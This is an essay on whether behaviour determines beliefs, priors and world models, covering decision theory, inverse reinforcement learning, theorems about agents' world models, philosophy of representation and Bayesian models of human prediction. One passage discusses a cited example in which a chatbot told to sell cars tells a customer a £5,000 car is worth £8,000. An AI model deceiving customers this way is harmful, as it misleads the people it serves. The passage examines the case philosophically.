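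The factory's coins land heads with probability 0.8 ("heads coins") or 0.2 ("tails coins"). Two inspectors, Ann and Ben, see one flip of each coin and label it. Ann thinks the two kinds are equally common, but considers it three times as bad to mislabel a heads coin as to mislabel a tails coin. Ben thinks 75% are heads coins and considers both mistakes equally bad. After a flip that lands tails, Ann's probability that the coin is a heads coin is 0.2, so her expected loss is 0.8 for the label "heads" and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for "tails". Ben's probability is 3/7, or about 0.43, so his expected loss is about 0.57 for "heads" and 0.43 for "tails". Both therefore write "tails". After a flip that lands heads, both write "heads", so they label every coin the same way even though they disagree about how common heads coins are.

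*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (Elliott, 2026) derives the same trade-off for utilities. The alternative probabilities can be almost anything, provided they are above zero wherever the originals are. They can even reverse which of two events is more likely. Elliott also shows that an observer can replace the probabilities with numbers that are not probabilities, if the observer also changes the rule that combines them with utilities. For example, the observer can replace each probability p with 10ᵖ, raise this number to the power of the utility and multiply the results instead of adding them. A bet worth 10 if it rains and 0 otherwise, with a 30% chance of rain, then scores 1,000 instead of 3. A certain gain of 2 scores 100 instead of 2, so the bet still ranks higher.

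Elliott regards the version with powers of ten as just another notation for the same beliefs, but he thinks the version that trades probability against utility attributes different beliefs to the person. The person's preferences fit both sets of beliefs equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence or further assumptions. Perception researchers try to separate probability from utility by changing only the prior or only the payoff.

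### Wald's complete class theorem

A researcher who can choose any prior can fit a very wide range of behaviour. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald showed how wide this range is. One decision rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. In the simplest version of Wald's complete class theorem, with a finite number of states and some technical conditions, every undominated rule minimises expected loss for some prior. In more general settings, some undominated rules are only limits of rules that are optimal for a prior.

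Consider an inspector who sees one flip and for whom both mistakes are equally bad. Four rules are possible without randomising:

| Rule | Errors on heads coins | Errors on tails coins | Optimal if the prior probability of a heads coin is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write "heads" | 0% | 100% | 0.8 or more |
| Write what the flip showed | 20% | 20% | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Always write "tails" | 100% | 0% | 0.2 or less |
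| Write the opposite of the flip | 80% | 80% | Never |

Every rule except the perverse fourth one is optimal under some prior. A researcher who finds a prior that fits has learned that the behaviour is not wasteful in this sense. But copying down each flip is optimal under every prior from 0.2 to 0.8, and an inspector can do it without any idea of how common the coins are. The fit would be more informative if the researcher first measured the factory's output and used it to predict the inspector's rule.

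### Inferring rewards from behaviour

If the loss can also be chosen freely, even the fourth rule fits, since it is ideal for an inspector who wants to mislabel coins. This problem affects inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour. (In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a numerical reward and learns to maximise it.) Researchers hope to use the inverse method to teach AI systems what people want.

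Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. It turns R into a policy p(R), a rule that gives an action for every situation. The observer sees only the policy.

For any planner p, define a perverse planner −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If we give the perverse planner the negative reward, the two reversals cancel:

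−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

A chess player who wins every game may want to win and choose the best moves. The player could also want to lose and always choose the worst moves for losing, or want nothing and have a planner that outputs these moves whatever the reward. With such a planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other, less serious ambiguities. Doubling all rewards doesn't change which actions are best, and if a person always acts optimally, an observer can narrow down the reward by watching them in many environments. But watching more tournaments would not distinguish a player who wants to win from one who wants to lose but always picks the worst moves for doing so, because both would keep winning. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add no information.

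Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the perverse player. They measure the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a short extra instruction, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanations in which the planner ignores the reward are probably simpler still, because a realistic account also has to specify human biases. This part of the argument is not fully rigorous, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that favours the realistic account. The argument therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

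People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about reward and planning that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. A program that infers goals from behaviour needs such assumptions too, as does a researcher who fits utilities to a language model's choices. Anderson's proof similarly showed that behaviour alone does not determine which representations a system uses.

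### Recovering a world model from a capable agent

An observer can learn far more by setting the agent's goals and knowing how well it achieves them. Richens and colleagues proved that, in this case, the choices of a sufficiently capable agent determine an approximate model of its environment.

Their environment has a finite number of states. When an agent in state s takes action a, it moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions, and it always sees which state it is in. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities, which is enough to predict the consequences of any plan.

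The agent receives goals such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in order. Goals can also offer a choice between two or more such sequences. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one: on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance. For any n above 1, an observer who sees only how the agent responds to goals can compute an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

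|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When P = 0.5 and n = 101, the bound for an agent with no failures is √(0.5/100), or about 0.071. At a failure rate of 50%, it is √(0.5/50), or 0.1. The bound is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound for an agent with no failures is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so even a very capable agent may know little about unlikely transitions.

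In the proof, the observer offers the agent bets. Suppose the observer wants to know how often pushing a door opens it. The observer gives the agent a goal that requires pushing the door 50 times. The agent can either step left first, and succeed if the door opens at most k times, or step right first, and succeed if it opens more than k times. Since the agent cannot influence how often the door opens, it does best to bet on the more likely result, and its first step shows which result it chose.

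The observer repeats the question with increasing values of k and notes where the agent switches from right to left. If P is 0.5, an ideal agent switches at k = 25, because the chance of at most 25 openings is about 56%, while the chance of at most 24 is about 44%. Dividing 25 by the 50 attempts gives the correct estimate. An agent with a failure rate of 50% may choose the less likely result, but only if it is at least half as likely as the other. It has to switch between k = 23 and k = 27, so the estimate lies between 0.46 and 0.54. Each attempt counts as two sub-goals and the first step as one, so 50 attempts have a depth of 101.

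This result avoids the ambiguities in the earlier theorems because it has fewer unknowns. The observer sets the goal rather than inferring it, and the agent's success depends on the real environment. This method recovers approximately correct probabilities, whereas Savage's recovers what an agent seems to believe, true or not. Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure would recover the agent's beliefs if we assumed instead that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model.

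Inferring a world model from an agent's choices requires the agent to have long-term goals. An agent that only tries to influence the next state needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It can press button A instead of button B without knowing whether their chances of success are 90% and 60% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an optimal agent of this kind put no limits on the probability that a given action leads to a given state. Their proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

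They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the agents with the least training and 0.066 for those with the most. With goals of depth 200, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031, and deeper goals brought almost no improvement. The procedure worked fairly well even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. But the agents had been built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from choices. It does not show that agents built without a model acquire one.

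### A model in the policy without planning

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that an agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. An extension of the theorem shows how much encoding a world model can differ from using one.

Cifuentes (2026) proved in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the result still holds for agents that choose partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half, and for agents that cannot fully see which state they are in, even if all states look identical. This is less surprising given that the goals only require the agent to get the bet right. After its first step, the agent can move at random, because with no time limit it will eventually reach the door and push it often enough. It may achieve the goal without ever noticing.

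We could therefore use a list of correct first steps and a random number generator to build an agent that succeeds at these goals. An observer could work out the door's probability from the list, as the theorem guarantees. But the agent would never predict what the door will do or compare two plans. The agent contains the information because whoever wrote the list put it there, as with the answers in the coin predictor's lookup table.

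Such a list is only practical for a limited set of goals. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that handles all of them could hardly store a separate answer for each. It would need a more compact method, and calculating from a model is an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to look for a model inside a very general agent, but it depends on memory limits that are not part of the theorem. Cifuentes adds that the result may fail if the agent must also achieve its goals quickly. It does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true states, because when all states look the same to the agent, it can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

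The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 as *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, is older and better known but supports a much weaker conclusion. As Richens and colleagues explain, it shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted this policy as a model, with actions standing for states. But the policy may assign the same action to every state. If one button resets a machine to zero from any state, a weight resting on the button regulates the machine perfectly, but nobody could learn anything about the machine's states from the weight.

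### Two internal models that fit the same behaviour

Even if an agent uses a world model, its behaviour may not show which one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to give patients the best chance of a good outcome. The AI has learned exactly what outcomes each treatment produces in ordinary patients. It now has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of ordinary patients already have.

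The patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Types 1 and 4 have this blood pressure anyway, and types 2, 3 and 5 do not. Two internal models agree about every combination of treatment, blood pressure and outcome in ordinary patients, but disagree about the effect of the drug:

| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
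| Patients on the second drug, according to the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, according to the second model | 80% | 40% |

The two models differ only in their predictions for types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen with the new blood pressure. With treatment 0, for example, type 4 does well and type 1 does badly in both models. The first model predicts that the other three types will do badly, so that one in five patients does well. The second predicts that all three will do well, which makes it four in five. An AI with either model gives ordinary patients treatment 1. When these patients start taking the second drug, an AI with the first model continues with treatment 1, while an AI with the second switches to treatment 0.

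Bellot and colleagues calculate how far such models can differ. With the drug, the AI's estimate of the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 can lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8, so an observer cannot rule out either choice. If nearly all ordinary patients already had the new blood pressure, the unseen remainder might be too small to reverse the preference, and the observer could then predict the choice. The models are mathematical descriptions of the AI's behaviour, and Bellot and colleagues make no claim about its cognitive architecture.

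These limits are consistent with the theorem about capable agents, which concerns new goals in an unchanging environment. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent can achieve every such goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It does need to know this when someone intervenes on one of them. Observing the AI in several environments, including some with related interventions, narrows down which models it could have. But if the AI learns only that something affecting blood pressure has changed, and not what, we can't use any record of its past choices to rule out either treatment.

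## Philosophical arguments over whether representation is more than a pattern in behaviour

Anderson and Moore compared systems that behave alike but differ inside, and treated the difference as a fact that behaviour does not reveal. Some philosophers deny that beliefs and desires are hidden facts of this kind. If they are right, a system that behaves in every way as if it believed something does believe it, and nobody needs to examine its internal workings to establish this.

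### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this view from the 1970s onward. To take the "intentional stance" towards something is to treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act to get it. People playing against a chess computer do this when they expect it to capture an undefended queen. They could in principle predict the move from the program or the circuits, but that would take far too long. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way really has beliefs.

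Dennett did not think these beliefs were fictions. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, down to the fingers dialling a number to order 500 shares. The Martians would still miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order. This regularity is a real pattern, and we describe it by saying the broker wants the shares.

Philosophers call such views interpretationism. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, use a definition on which a system believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Interpretationists disagree about what evidence the interpreter may use. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts two proposals from the 1970s. Donald Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to go on, while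 David Lewis's had all the physical facts about the person, including facts about the brain. Internal evidence may therefore still be needed on Lewis's version, and Chalmers notes that programmes like Lewis's have gradually replaced those that rely on behaviour alone.

### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) described a machine meant to refute any account of intelligence in terms of behaviour alone. A person and the machine type remarks to each other for an hour. The amount anyone can type in an hour is limited, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers list every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. When the person types A, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with A and prints the next remark, B. When the person answers C, it finds one that begins with A, B, C and prints the remark that follows.

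Block imagined a machine that could converse as well as a clever person just by searching a list. He concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own and that the intelligence it shows is its programmers'. If he is right, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

One objection is that no such machine could be built. If the person has 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, which is probably a low estimate, there are 10⁸¹ possible sequences after 27 turns, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block answered that he needed only a possible machine, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were nothing but behaviour, the machine would be intelligent even if it could exist only in a larger universe than ours.

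Block's answer seems right about the definition, but the size of the table still matters for real systems. A language model with a trillion weights cannot store 10⁸¹ replies, so it must compute them in some more compact way, but the size limit doesn't show which way. In the coin example, the size limit rules out a lookup table for a hundred flips but doesn't help us choose between the grid and the counters.

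Interpretationists can also point out that beliefs depend on what a system would do, not only on what it has done. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes this emphasis on dispositions to act as common ground between interpretationists and some neighbouring schools. This point works against simple tables like the coin predictor's, which had no rows for news and so failed when someone announced that the coin came from the factory. But Block's machine has a reply to every remark the person might type, including news and trick questions. It fails only when the hour is up or when someone asks it to do something other than type. A larger table could cover a longer conversation, or even a lifetime of sights and movements.

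The machine and a person would differ in how their answers changed if they were altered. If we deleted every row in which the machine states that Paris is in France, it would still recommend Paris to someone planning a trip to France, whereas a person who lost that belief would change many other answers too. But an interpretationist who appeals to this difference is no longer relying on behaviour alone.

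The remaining option is to accept that the machine has beliefs. This is open to DeVita's objection, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, that interpretationists attribute mental states to too many artificial systems. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, gives the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements back into questions and could be described as wanting to know more about them.

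Berger and Dung report a stricter test from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who require a theory that attributes beliefs and desires to score best on a combination of predictive accuracy, precision and tractability. ELIZA fails this test because its short script is easy to use and predicts its replies better than any desire would. Block's machine seems to pass, since nobody could make predictions from a table with 10⁸¹ rows, while a modest list of beliefs and desires would predict its replies quite well. An interpretationist who wants to exclude the machine has to add a condition about internal processes.

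### What realists require of a representation

Realists about representation hold that representations are internal states that help to cause behaviour. Chalmers finds that most theories explain the content of such a state by information (what causes the state), use (how the state affects later processing and behaviour) or both. On an informational account, neurons that detect edges represent edges because their firing correlates with edges. This approach works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open, so theorists increasingly combine the two.

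Realists also require that a representation can be wrong, which is hard to explain. Frogs snap at flies, but also at small pellets. If a state in the frog represents whatever sets it off, it represents "fly or pellet", and the frog never makes a mistake. Some theories avoid this result by tying what a state represents to the environment in which the state evolved or the system learned. On such a theory, if the state helped the frog's ancestors because it responded to flies, it represents "fly" and is wrong when a pellet sets it off.

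The heads counter in the coin predictor carries information that the machine uses, and it can also be wrong. If dirt on the sensor makes one tail register as a head, the count is one too high, and this error explains the bad prediction. What the counter represents also depends on its surroundings. In a car park, the same two counters could track red cars among all cars, so we could not tell from a complete description of the machine's insides that it represents coin flips.

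Bielecka and Miłkowski argue in *Representationalism and Rationality* that any rational agent that can make mistakes must have representations. In their main example, Alice waits for a bus to the university, unaware that the service ended the day before. If she were rational and had an accurate picture of her situation, she would do something more likely to get her there. So either she is irrational or she misrepresents the situation, and since she seems perfectly rational, we should attribute a false belief to her. Bielecka and Miłkowski make the same argument about a dog that looks for a bone its owner has already taken away.

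Interpretationists can agree up to this point, since Dennett would also attribute a false belief to Alice. Bielecka and Miłkowski anticipate this and add an argument about learning. Agents learn from their mistakes, sometimes without being aware of it, and become more successful. Bielecka and Miłkowski explain this improvement by internal states that become more accurate, and they argue that those states must exist physically to have such effects.

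This explanation of flexible learning is plausible, but its support is uneven. Bielecka and Miłkowski rely partly on the good regulator theorem, which even a weight resting on a reset button can satisfy. They also accept that some control systems adapt through simple feedback that need not be sensitive to what a model represents. Even when learning does involve representations, they need not be the ones in a rational model. For example, the counter machine's predictions tend to improve with every flip, although it has no separate state for any particular bias.

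### Representation as a tool for explanation

Richmond argues in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that we can understand why scientists talk about representations without first defining the term. Suppose you found a computer on a beach and wanted to know how it works. You would probably treat its electrical signals as 1s and 0s, guess that it adds numbers, and look inside for parts that behave like logic gates. Talking about the signals as representations lets you use the structure of a logical model to describe that of the machine.

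Researchers have done something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device that calculated astronomical relationships. They debate what one part, a pin that moves in a slot, represents. Those who connect it with irregularities in the Moon's motion can check whether the pin moves as their model of the Moon requires. Richmond thinks this work justifies talk of representation, whether or not the mechanism represents the Moon in a philosophically strict sense.

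Richmond's account does not rely on a definition of representation, but it still ties representational explanations to what happens inside a system. If we describe the grid machine as holding a weight for each possible bias, we learn which parts to change and what to expect. The same description would lead us to look for 1,001 parts in the counter machine, which has only two.

### Having a belief and holding a data structure

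Interpretationists and realists often fail to distinguish whether a system has a certain belief from whether it holds a particular data structure. After seven heads in ten flips, an interpretationist may say that all three coin machines believe, to degree 0.667, that the next flip will land heads. But only the grid machine stores a weight for each bias. The interpretationist cannot infer this from the belief, because the same belief fits all three machines.

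Even under interpretationism, a good fit to a rational model does not show that a system has internal parts matching those of the model. An interpretationist who says that a system "has a prior" may mean only that it behaves as an agent with that prior would. A good enough fit supports that claim, but the claim does not imply that the system stores the prior separately or that anyone could edit it without changing the rest of the system. Researchers who say that the brain contains priors, as realists about Bayesian perception do, usually mean something stronger, so they need evidence about the brain or about how behaviour changes when the task does.

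Behaviour can also fail to determine what someone believes. The inspectors Ann and Ben, for example, label every coin in the same way although they disagree about how common heads coins are. An interpretationist who sees only the labels needs a further principle to choose between the two combinations of prior and loss, or must accept that neither is more correct.

Internal evidence has a similar limit. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes. A lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent, and argue accordingly, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, while acceptance varies with the stakes. Both can guide action and fit together with other states, so finding an internal state that does these things does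 not show whether it is belief or acceptance. Friedman and Duede recommend varying the evidence and the stakes separately and observing how the system behaves.

### Beliefs in language models

Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply interpretationism to language models. In a comment on pauldfr's Substack, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates. Whether a system has beliefs depends on whether the best theory of its behaviour includes them, just as the best geological theory settles whether plates exist. In Goldstein's view, such beliefs are real but need not involve structured internal representations. Goldstein and Lederman also treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so a model that plays a pirate in one chat and a doctor in another has no single set of beliefs.

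Interpretationism can also explain how a model uses a new name to refer to something new. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider whether models, like photocopiers, only pass on meaning that people have already created. New names are hard to explain if so, but an interpretationist can appeal to the model's own intentions, because on this view a model needs only the right overall pattern of behaviour to have them.

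In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. The term leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. By contrast, Goldstein and Levinstein examine an account on which belief requires both internal representations and dispositions to act on them. They do not consider the evidence about language models decisive.

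Chalmers's approach to propositional interpretability relies on more than behaviour. Its long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of an AI system's beliefs, goals and probabilities. For example, researchers might record that a chess program has the goal of winning and gives a certain queen move an 80% chance of achieving it. They would derive the record from the system's algorithm, weights and activations, together with facts about its environment. They would have to identify attitudes as well as topics, because believing that banks often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from having that as a goal. No current method produces such a record, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

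Even a complete thought log would not show which data structures the system uses. Chalmers argues that a neural network can have beliefs and desires without an architecture built around them, and without storing anything like sentences. Identifying the data structures would therefore require also recording the mechanisms behind each entry, which Chalmers calls "mechanism logging".

Berger and Dung discuss an example from Murray Shanahan and colleagues in which a chatbot, instructed to sell cars for more than they are worth, tells a customer that a £5,000 car is worth £8,000. Interpretationists may attribute an intention to deceive to the agent in that conversation if doing so predicts what it says next. Shanahan and colleagues attribute the intention only to a character that the model is playing. Both views can draw on the same transcript, which does not show whether the network's weights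 encode the car's true value.

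## Bayesian models fitted to human judgements

Psychologists who fit Bayesian models to people's judgements often say that people "have" a certain prior. The debate over one well-known study shows how much a close fit between model and judgements can establish about what people know and how they use that knowledge.

### Predicting a total from a partial value

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) gave undergraduates one partial value and asked them to guess the total. For example, students were asked how much a film would earn altogether if it had taken $10 million so far, how long a poem was if a friend quoted line 5 of it, and how long a pharaoh would reign in total if he had already ruled for 11 years.

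One group of 208 students and another of 142 each answered questions on five topics. For each topic, a student saw one of five values and made one prediction. Both groups predicted how long a marriage would last, but 52% of the answers were "forever", so Griffiths and Tenenbaum left this topic out. The other eight topics had between 126 and 197 usable answers each, or roughly 25 to 40 for each value.

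They compared the median answers with a Bayesian model that predicts the total T from the partial value t. For most topics, they took the prior p(T) from public records, including the takings of 5,302 films and the lengths of 1,000 poems. For the likelihood, they assumed that someone is equally likely to come across a film, a reign or a life at any point in its course, so p(t | T) = 1/T for any t up to T. This likelihood favours smaller totals. For example, a film that ends up with $20 million is five times as likely to be at the $10 million mark as one that ends up with $100 million.

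Film takings roughly follow a power law, p(T) ∝ T^(−γ), with many small films and a few enormous successes. Multiplying this prior by 1/T gives a posterior proportional to T^(−(γ+1)) for totals of at least t. The integral of that expression from t upwards is t^(−γ)/γ, and dividing by it makes the posterior add up to 1:

p(T | t) = γ t^γ / T^(γ+1)

The probability that the total exceeds some guess t\* is the integral of this from t\* upwards, which is (t/t\*)^γ. The model's guess is the median of the posterior, where this probability is one half:

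(t/t\*)^γ = 1/2, so t\* = 2^(1/γ) × t

The best guess is therefore always the same multiple of the observed value. For films the multiple is about 1.5, which corresponds to a γ of about 1.7. A film that has taken $6 million should reach about $9 million, and one that has taken $40 million should reach about $60 million.

Other priors lead to different rules. Life spans are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. The model predicts about 75 for anyone much younger than that, and slightly more than the current age for the very old. For reigns, Griffiths and Tenenbaum used an Erlang distribution, p(T) ∝ T e^(−T/β). The likelihood's factor of 1/T cancels the T, so the best guess is t + β ln 2, which adds the same number of years to the time already reigned, however long that is.

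The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the model's predictions for life spans, film takings, film running times, poem lengths and the terms of members of the US House of Representatives. They were also close to the predictions for cake baking times, which follow an irregular distribution. A single rule applied to every topic would not have produced these answers. For instance, a fixed prior proportional to 1/T implies doubling every value, which gives a predicted life span of 122 for a man of 61.

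Griffiths and Tenenbaum did not adjust the model to the answers on these topics, which makes the match more impressive. For telephone waiting times, however, the true distribution was in dispute, so they looked for the prior that best fitted the answers. They arrived at a power law with γ = 2.43, which predicts a total wait of about 1.33 times the time already waited. Because this fit was used to estimate the prior, it cannot also count as a test of it.

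### Two remembered examples instead of a distribution

In 1906, the scientist Francis Galton collected visitors' guesses of the weight of an ox at a livestock show. The average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, although no individual needed to know much about oxen. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in a paper also called *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, suspected that the students' median answers were accurate for the same reason. They simulated people who follow a simple procedure:

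1. Recall k examples of the kind of thing in question, such as the takings of k films.
2. Discard any that are smaller than the value in the question.
3. Answer with the smallest of those that remain.
4. If none remain, add a fixed proportion g to the value in the question.

With k = 2 and g = 0.3, the medians of these simulated groups were closer to the students' medians than the Bayesian predictions were on six of the eight topics. The exceptions were reigns and life spans. Few people recall anyone who lived past 96, so for a man of that age the procedure usually gives an estimate of 124.8 years. Setting g to 0.03 for life spans fixed this and gave a better fit than the Bayesian model, but it also built in some knowledge about how long people live.

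The table compares the Bayesian predictions for films with the answers of two imaginary people who use the procedure. One recalls films that took $20 million and $70 million, and the other recalls films that took $3 million and $12 million.

| Takings so far ($ million) | Bayesian model | Recalls 20 and 70 | Recalls 3 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 20 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 20 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 12 |
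| 40 | 60 | 70 | 52 |
| 100 | 150 | 130 | 130 |

Both people's answers stay flat as the takings rise, and then jump. But different people recall different films, so their jumps come in different places, and the median over a large group rises smoothly. Each student in the original study gave only one answer per topic, so the flat stretches and jumps could not have shown up in the data. Choosing the smallest remaining example also favours smaller totals, much as the 1/T in the Bayesian likelihood does.

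Mozer and colleagues considered the procedure a fundamentally different account, not merely the algorithm by which people carry out Bayesian inference. They would not have thought so if the simulation had needed 20 examples per person. But someone who knows of only two poems, with 5 and 12 lines, does not know how poem lengths are distributed. The two accounts therefore disagree about what each person knows as well as how they calculate, and a fit to group medians could not show which is right on either point.

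### Asking the same people repeatedly

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, tried to separate the two accounts. They gave 35 people a chain of 20 questions on each of eight topics, with the topics mixed in random order. After the first question in a chain, a computer chose each partial value at random between zero and the person's previous answer in that chain. Someone who said a film would take $60 million might be asked, in the next film question, about a film that had taken $22 million so far.

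A person with two fixed examples soon starts repeating one answer. Suppose they remember people who died at 70 and 89, and the first question is about a man of 83. They answer 89. Each later question gives an age between 0 and their previous answer, so they keep answering 89 until the age is 70 or less, and then they answer 70. Every age after that is at most 70, so their answer stays at 70. In simulations, the last ten answers in a chain were identical 77% of the time for films and at least 94% of the time for the other five topics that Lewandowsky and colleagues analysed.

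Now suppose a person with the correct prior answers by drawing a total at random from the posterior, so that more probable totals come up more often. If the previous answer T followed the prior, then t follows the distribution p(t), and the new answer T′ again follows the prior:

Σ p(T′ | t) p(t) = p(T′),

where the sum runs over all values of t. Under mild conditions, the chain also approaches this distribution from any starting value. The later answers should therefore reproduce the true distribution of film takings or life spans.

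In the last ten questions, participants' answers still rose by an average of $0.86 million for each extra $1 million a film had taken, and only one of the 35 people showed no rise. The rise was smaller for life spans, at 0.22 years per year of age, but the Bayesian model also predicts nearly constant answers for most ages. The overall distribution of answers was closer to the Bayesian predictions on four of the six topics, while the two-example procedure fitted slightly better on poems and life spans.

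The experiment also bears on how people choose an answer. If someone with the correct prior for films always gave the median, each answer would be 1.5 times a random fraction of the one before, so the answers would typically shrink to about 55% of the previous value at each step and approach zero. Both the median and random draws had fitted the 2006 data equally well. But Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the prior and the way of choosing from the same answers, so they cannot identify each separately. A different prior combined with another way of choosing might also fit.

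They describe another mechanism that their experiment cannot rule out. A person might have a large store of examples and recall a few new ones for each question, discard those that are too small, and pick one of the rest with a probability proportional to 1/T. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Its answers would match those of the full Bayesian model, although the person would store only individual films and lives, not probabilities. The experiment is strong evidence that people do not rely on a small, fixed set of examples, and it shows that individuals know more than Mozer and colleagues had supposed, but it does not show what form that knowledge takes.

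### Criticisms of Bayesian models, and the replies

By 2011, the number of Bayesian models in psychology had grown rapidly. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that much of this work tried to explain behaviour from rational principles alone and ignored psychological and neural processes. They compared it to behaviourism, which had also set mechanisms aside. They thought the models had too few constraints, because researchers made little use of process data and seldom measured the environment they assumed. They also argued that many models restated theories that psychologists had already proposed in mechanistic terms. Their response to commentators, *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011), recommended an "enlightened" approach that combines rational and mechanistic explanation.

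In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied that the position under attack did not exist. They wrote that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms, representations and neural circuits, pay attention to the structure of the environment, and compare rival models. Another commentary, *Don't throw out the Bayes with the bathwater* (2011), agreed that Bayesian models do not reject mechanism, but accepted some of the criticism and called for these models to meet the same empirical standards as others.

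Griffiths and Tenenbaum's study measured the environment, so that part of the criticism does not apply to it. The part about processes does apply, because the data consist only of final answers. Even when researchers care about mechanisms, a model's fit to such data may give little evidence about them.

Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012) objected mainly to the flexibility of Bayesian models. According to Hahn's summary in *The Bayesian boom* (2014), they argued that researchers can choose priors, likelihoods and utilities so freely that they can present almost any behaviour as optimal, and that the resulting models rarely predict better than simpler ones. *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011) sketches a proof that if nothing restricts these choices, all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality.

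Even the film predictions involve such a choice. The median is the best guess if the penalty for an error is proportional to its size. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best guess is the posterior mean, which for this power law is γ/(γ − 1), or about 2.4, times the observed value. If only a near-exact answer is rewarded, the best guess is the most probable total, which is the observed value itself. For a film that has taken $40 million, the optimal predictions under these three rules would be $60 million, about $96 million and $40 million respectively. Griffiths and Tenenbaum used the median for every topic, which limits the problem, but a researcher who chose a different rule for each topic could fit a much wider range of judgements.

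Hahn replies that a flexible model can still make definite predictions once its parameters are set. One example is Anderson's rational model of how people sort objects into categories. Its prior includes a parameter c, and after n objects the probability that the next one starts a new category is (1 − c)/((1 − c) + cn). After ten objects, this is 9% if c is 0.5 and 47% if c is 0.1. Researchers still tested the model across values of c and found that rival models did better. Hahn also points to studies with no free parameters, such as experiments from the 1960s in which people judged which bag some coloured poker chips had come from. The experimenter set the probabilities by choosing what each bag contained.

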